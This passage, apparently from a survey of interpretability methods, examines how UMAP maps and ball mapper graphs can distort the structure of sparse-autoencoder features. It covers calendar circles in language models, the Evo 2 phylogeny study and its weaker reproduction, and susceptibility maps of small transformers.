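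The tool shows a UMAP map of the selected features beside a graph made with the ball mapper algorithm. The algorithm chooses some points as centres, so that balls of a fixed radius around them cover all the points. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a point. For points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and a radius of 1.5, it could choose 0, 2 and 10 as centres. The first ball contains 0 and 1, the second 1 and 2, and the third only 10. The first two nodes are linked because their balls share the point at 1, and the third node is isolated.

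The balls come from distances between the original vectors, so the features in a node are close to its centre in the original space. The clusters in the tool that Rathore and colleagues built for image classifiers also come from these distances. In one node, Yan and colleagues found three features for music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, although UMAP had distorted how close they were. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, at the border between food and animals.

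The graph also has artifacts. In the middle layers, Yan and colleagues saw two large clusters on the UMAP map but many small ones in the graph, and they interpret the small ones as specialisation that UMAP had missed. But by default the tool keeps reducing the radius until no node holds more than five features, which by itself breaks large groups into small ones. Yan and colleagues also followed a path through the graph from mathematics to computer science, but each link requires only that neighbouring balls share a point, so the features at the two ends may be nearly perpendicular.

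The selection of features for the graph also depends on text explanations, and Yan and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation. They support their case against UMAP with examples but don't measure neighbour overlap for either the graph or the UMAP view, so it is not known how much more faithful the graph is.

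## Circles, trees and other shapes

A cluster of weekdays on a map implies only that the days lie near one another. A ring also implies that the network places them in order, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers have reported rings of this kind, a tree of bacterial species, and a long body with a fin. Like the smooth paths across activation atlases, these shapes need supporting evidence from the original high-dimensional space.

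### What a neighbour graph does to a ring

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1. The distance between two days is then 0.87 if they are adjacent, 1.56 if they are two steps apart, and 1.95 if they are three steps apart. UMAP works from each point's nearest neighbours, so the shape it draws depends on how many points there are for each day.

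If there is one point per day of the week and UMAP uses two neighbours per point, each day links to the day before and the day after, and the graph is a ring. With UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, each day links to all six others, and the map will probably show a small clump. This could happen on a map of decoder vectors if the dictionary has one feature per day. With a thousand sentences per day, the 15 nearest neighbours of a Monday vector may all be other Mondays. If they are, and the same is true for the other days, the graph splits into seven separate pieces and loses the order of the days. The map then shows seven islands, whose order depends on the starting layout.

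An uneven ring can also open into an arc. If consecutive days are 44 degrees apart, except for a gap of 96 degrees between Sunday and Monday, then Sunday's two nearest neighbours are Saturday and Friday, and Monday's are Tuesday and Wednesday. No link crosses the gap, so the map can show a line that starts on Monday and ends on Sunday.

*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) reports a similar failure. On a synthetic loop shaped like a pair of eyeglasses, UMAP left a gap at a neighbourhood size of 15. A larger neighbourhood size could close the gap, but did not help in the same way with a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Poor starting positions for the points can also distort the picture, and Kobak and Linderman got a knot from a circle this way.

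Even when a map correctly shows a ring, it can get the ring's thickness wrong. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) describes a test of UMAP on 1,000 points from a wide, flat ring. The points were already two-dimensional, so UMAP only had to reproduce them. It kept the ring shape but shrank the width of the band almost to nothing. A thin curve on a map may therefore be a wide band in the original space, with a lot of variation across it.

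Persistent homology is a way to look for rings without a map. It links all pairs of points closer than some distance, treats every triangle of links as filled in, and increases the distance step by step. For the regular heptagon, a loop appears at a distance of 0.87 and is filled in at 1.95. A loop that lasts over such a long range is good evidence of a ring, because noise mostly produces loops that disappear quickly.

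### Days, months and years

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found rings without UMAP. They used SAEs for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, a larger language model, and first grouped the decoder vectors by cosine similarity. They reasoned that an SAE is more likely to learn many directions around a circle than to rebuild it from a few fixed ones, because the latter would require several features to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring directions around the circle have a high cosine similarity, so the grouping would tend to put them together.

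They then rebuilt the activation vectors using only one group's features, skipping tokens where none of those features was active, and applied PCA to the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared on the second and third axes, because the first reflected how strongly the features were active.

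Engels and colleagues picked the axes that showed the circles best, but chance is unlikely to explain why the days and months appear in calendar order. Ignoring direction, seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve items in almost 20 million. PCA also cannot increase distances, so days on opposite sides of the circle are at least as far apart in the rebuilt vectors as they are in the plot.

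A two-dimensional pattern could still come from two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, while different breeds of dog would rarely be active together. To test for independence, they searched all rotations for the pair of axes with the least mutual information. To test for the other case, they searched for the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points:

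M = max P( |v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is a point in the plane, and the search covers all directions v and shifts c. Two features that are never active together form a cross. One arm of the cross fits inside a band, so M is at least 0.5 if each feature is active half the time. M is only about 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle, and 2/7, or about 0.29, for seven tight clumps at the corners of a heptagon.

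The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on a score that combines the two tests. When the tests were combined another way, the months ranked 105th. The tests help narrow a search, but there is no threshold above which a group counts as a true circle. Engels and colleagues do not know whether the other high-scoring groups represent something they failed to recognise.

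The best evidence comes from changing the activations. The researchers gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so this task can't show that GPT-2 uses its circles.

For the other two models, they reduced the vectors at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the corners of a heptagon. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's corner and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

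A linear map from five dimensions can, to some extent, force seven points into a circle. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem by using the plane that the SAE features had already picked out, since a linear map from two dimensions can only rotate, stretch or skew the points. In layer 8 of Mistral, this version put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on average in the model's raw scores, making it about seven times as likely as the old one. The circle fitted to five components gave a lead of 2.58. But when the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32 and the fitted circle gave none.

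The linear projection let the researchers change the day and leave the rest of the calculation to the model. A UMAP map could not have supported this experiment, because a position on it does not correspond to a direction in activation space and so gives them nothing to write back into the network.

In most of the plots, the days form clumps with empty space between them, and UMAP could easily draw these as seven separate clusters. Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, so at least some of the empty space came from the choice of text.

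### Curves that a dictionary cuts into pieces

The dictionary represents the single weekday circle with several features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studied how far this division can go by training small SAEs on points from a circle. Two coordinates fully describe a circle, yet the SAEs kept lowering their training loss by dividing it into more, shorter arcs, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of features.

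A large dictionary could waste much of its capacity this way. In one simulation with a single common curve, an SAE with 100 million features captured only 3 million different properties of the data. But when Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs did not keep dividing the shape into more arcs. The points on GPT-2's weekday circle vary in this way, so the first simulation may overstate the waste. The researchers leave open what happens in real networks.

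Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a real network, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* PCA of its activation vectors showed curves for days, ages, temperatures and colours. They trained five types of SAE and counted how many features each needed to rebuild each curve. A few features could span a whole curve, but the SAEs needed many more features than the curve has dimensions. Individual features covered overlapping stretches of the curve. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

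On a map of decoder vectors, these pieces could look like a cluster of separate concepts. A label such as "days of the week" would be correct, but the number of points and the gaps between them would depend on how the SAE had cut up the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why dictionaries from different seeds disagree, since two runs can cut the same curve in different places. But Paulo and Belrose found that most unmatched features had partners unrelated to them, which counts against this explanation.

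The features that make up a curve may not lie together on the map. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important features for each of three curves (colours, days and temperature) and compared ways of grouping them. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors did not recover the three groups, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find their circles.

Both results are possible, because the similarity between features depends on how finely the SAE divides a curve. If 24 features divide a circle evenly, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so close neighbours link the whole circle. With three evenly spaced features, every pair has a similarity of −0.5. A test with three features per curve is closer to the second case, and nine features are too few to judge cosine similarity in general.

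Two measures based on activity worked best. One was how often a feature is active when another is. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active features (s = 1) and inactive ones (s = −1) a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. If one feature responds to Monday and another to Thursday, they are rarely active on the same token, so Jᵢⱼ is strongly negative. Bhalla and colleagues treat strong exclusion, like strong joint activity, as a sign that two features belong together. A map of plain co-activation would place such mutually exclusive features far apart. They found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this kind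 of grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the signal.

### Triangles that might hold beliefs

Decoder vectors can belong to the same object without being similar, since even two perpendicular vectors share a plane. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore grouped 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B with k-subspace clustering. This method resembles k-means but describes each group by a low-dimensional subspace instead of an average point. Each vector joins the group whose subspace it fits best.

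Levinson looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives, called simplexes. If any of three hidden states could have produced a text, a network could store their probabilities as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 place the point at the average of the corners with those weights. Earlier studies found such shapes in transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states.

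Thirteen groups of features in Gemma looked like shapes with three or four corners. But such a shape can also appear because different features cover different parts of a region, even if the network doesn't use a point's position between the corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, and it would appear even in a perfect projection. To rule it out, Levinson tested whether position in the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the three comparison groups made from randomly chosen features passed.

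With only three comparison groups, all five successes would fall among the 13 real groups about 29 per cent of the time even if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real. The random groups were also mostly larger, with 17 to 51 features compared with 4 to 26, so they had more chances to include one good predictor.

Steering was inconclusive. Levinson pushed activations toward a chosen corner and had another model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for the eight real groups with usable descriptions and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. The group that scored highest seems to represent grammatical person. That group passed the prediction test near the corners but not in the interior, and the judge could not reliably recognise its second-person corner even in ordinary text. Levinson presents the findings as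 preliminary.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

Biologists have measured how closely bacterial species are related, so researchers can compare a network's arrangement of species with an outside standard. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) does this for Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences. For each of more than 2,400 species, the researchers fed the model randomly chosen stretches of 4,000 DNA letters, together covering about 5 per cent of the genome, and averaged the activation vectors from the second half of each stretch. Random sampling matters because matching genes from related species would produce similar vectors whatever the model had learned.

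Goodfire used UMAP only for a first look. The map had branches like a tree, and species of the same class tended to lie together. To measure the arrangement, Goodfire linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle, the smallest number that joined all the species into one graph. It defined the distance between two species as the length of the shortest path between them in the graph.

The heptagon shows why measuring distance along a path can work better than measuring it in a straight line. Days three steps apart are 1.95 apart in a straight line, only 2.25 times the length of one step. Along the heptagon's edges, the distance is 2.60, exactly three steps. In Evo 2, path length rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except for the most distant pairs. Almost all of those pairs involved Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and unusually small genomes.

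Goodfire also trained a linear projection to 10 dimensions so that the angles between species would match their evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree left out of training. The second figure is the better guide, because training directly rewarded a match for the species in the first. The 10 dimensions held about 70 per cent of the variance.

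*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the study in four and a half days. It used 2,458 species and got much weaker correlations:

| Measure compared with evolutionary distance | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through the graph | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in the fitted 10 dimensions | 0.98 | 0.504 |

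Yet the write-up describes the UMAP map of the 10 dimensions as qualitatively similar to Goodfire's, with clear classes but a less clear tree. Maps that look alike can come from data with very different correlations. The reproduction took its species from three files of training data, which may cover the tree unevenly. The write-up also mentions five samples per genome. If these were single stretches of 4,000 letters, they would cover 0.5 per cent of a genome of 4 million letters and give noisier averages.

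Even the stronger result may not mean that Evo 2 represents ancestry. Related bacteria use similar proportions of DNA letters and short combinations of them, and Goodfire found that these proportions predict positions in the 10 dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent the proportions instead. Goodfire does not report the same analysis for the raw proportions or for an untrained network, either of which might also reproduce part of the tree. Another useful test would be to build a tree from the vectors and compare its branches with those of the accepted tree.

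### A body with a spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, relied on UMAP much more. They mapped susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network is involved in predicting a particular token. To estimate them, they made many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that do little harm. For one attention head, φ is the rise in the model's average loss when that head changes. The loss on the chosen token is ℓ, and the average loss is L. The susceptibility is

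χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

As a simplified example, suppose that two changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and that ℓ − L is 0.4 after the first change and 0.8 after the second. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Greater damage to the head raises this token's loss more than it raises the average loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

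The model was a small transformer with 16 attention heads, so each token had 16 susceptibilities. A three-dimensional UMAP of 260,000 tokens showed a long, thin body with coloured bands for different kinds of token. Wang and colleagues call this body the rainbow serpent, and they call a group of space characters that stuck out from it the spacing fin.

| Structure on the map | In the first three PCA axes | In the four training seeds |
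|---|---|---|
| Long body | Yes, on the first axis | All four |
| Bands from back to belly | Yes, on the second axis | All four |
| Spacing fin | No | All four |
| Fin separating from the body during training | No | Two of four |

The length of the body is well supported, since the first PCA axis holds 95 per cent of the variance. This axis runs from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads oppose. The second axis holds 2.6 per cent and separates repeated sequences, such as a second "the cat" in the same text, from other tokens. The heads already known to handle such repetition stand out on this axis. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of training, the second axis's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent, which matches the thickening of the body on the map.

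The fin depends more on UMAP. On a plot of the first three PCA axes, its tokens lie in a dense cluster inside the head of the serpent. The remaining axes together account for only 1.6 per cent of the variance. UMAP can bring out a difference this small if it is consistent, but the size of the fin on the map does not show how large the difference is.

Wang and colleagues checked the fin in other ways. They dismissed any pattern that disappeared at some neighbourhood size between 15 and the equivalent of 8,000. They also grouped space characters by how many spaces came before them and averaged the original susceptibilities in each group, and the averages changed as the number of spaces grew. The ordering along the fin therefore has support outside the map, but the fin's outline and the points where it joins the body do not.

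They conclude that the model learns to tell spaces apart and count them, but they do not explain how. A simpler possibility is that each space makes the model more certain that another will follow, which would also change the susceptibilities. Comparing spaces that the model predicts with equal confidence would help separate the two explanations.

In the follow-up *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) call UMAP's role "purely illustrative". They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the language model Pythia-14M, linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the original space, and searched the resulting graph for groups with low conductance. Conductance is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. If a group's members have 100 link ends in total and 10 belong to links that leave the group, its conductance is 0.1.

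The search found 510 groups. One held asterisks used for multiplication, another held asterisks used to format text, and a third held different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the graph with susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, the groups still had a conductance clearly below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. This is evidence that the groups are not just a quirk of one small model or of a projection. However, the link weights adapt to local density, so low conductance means that a group's members are mostly one another's neighbours, but it doesn't measure how wide the gap around them is.
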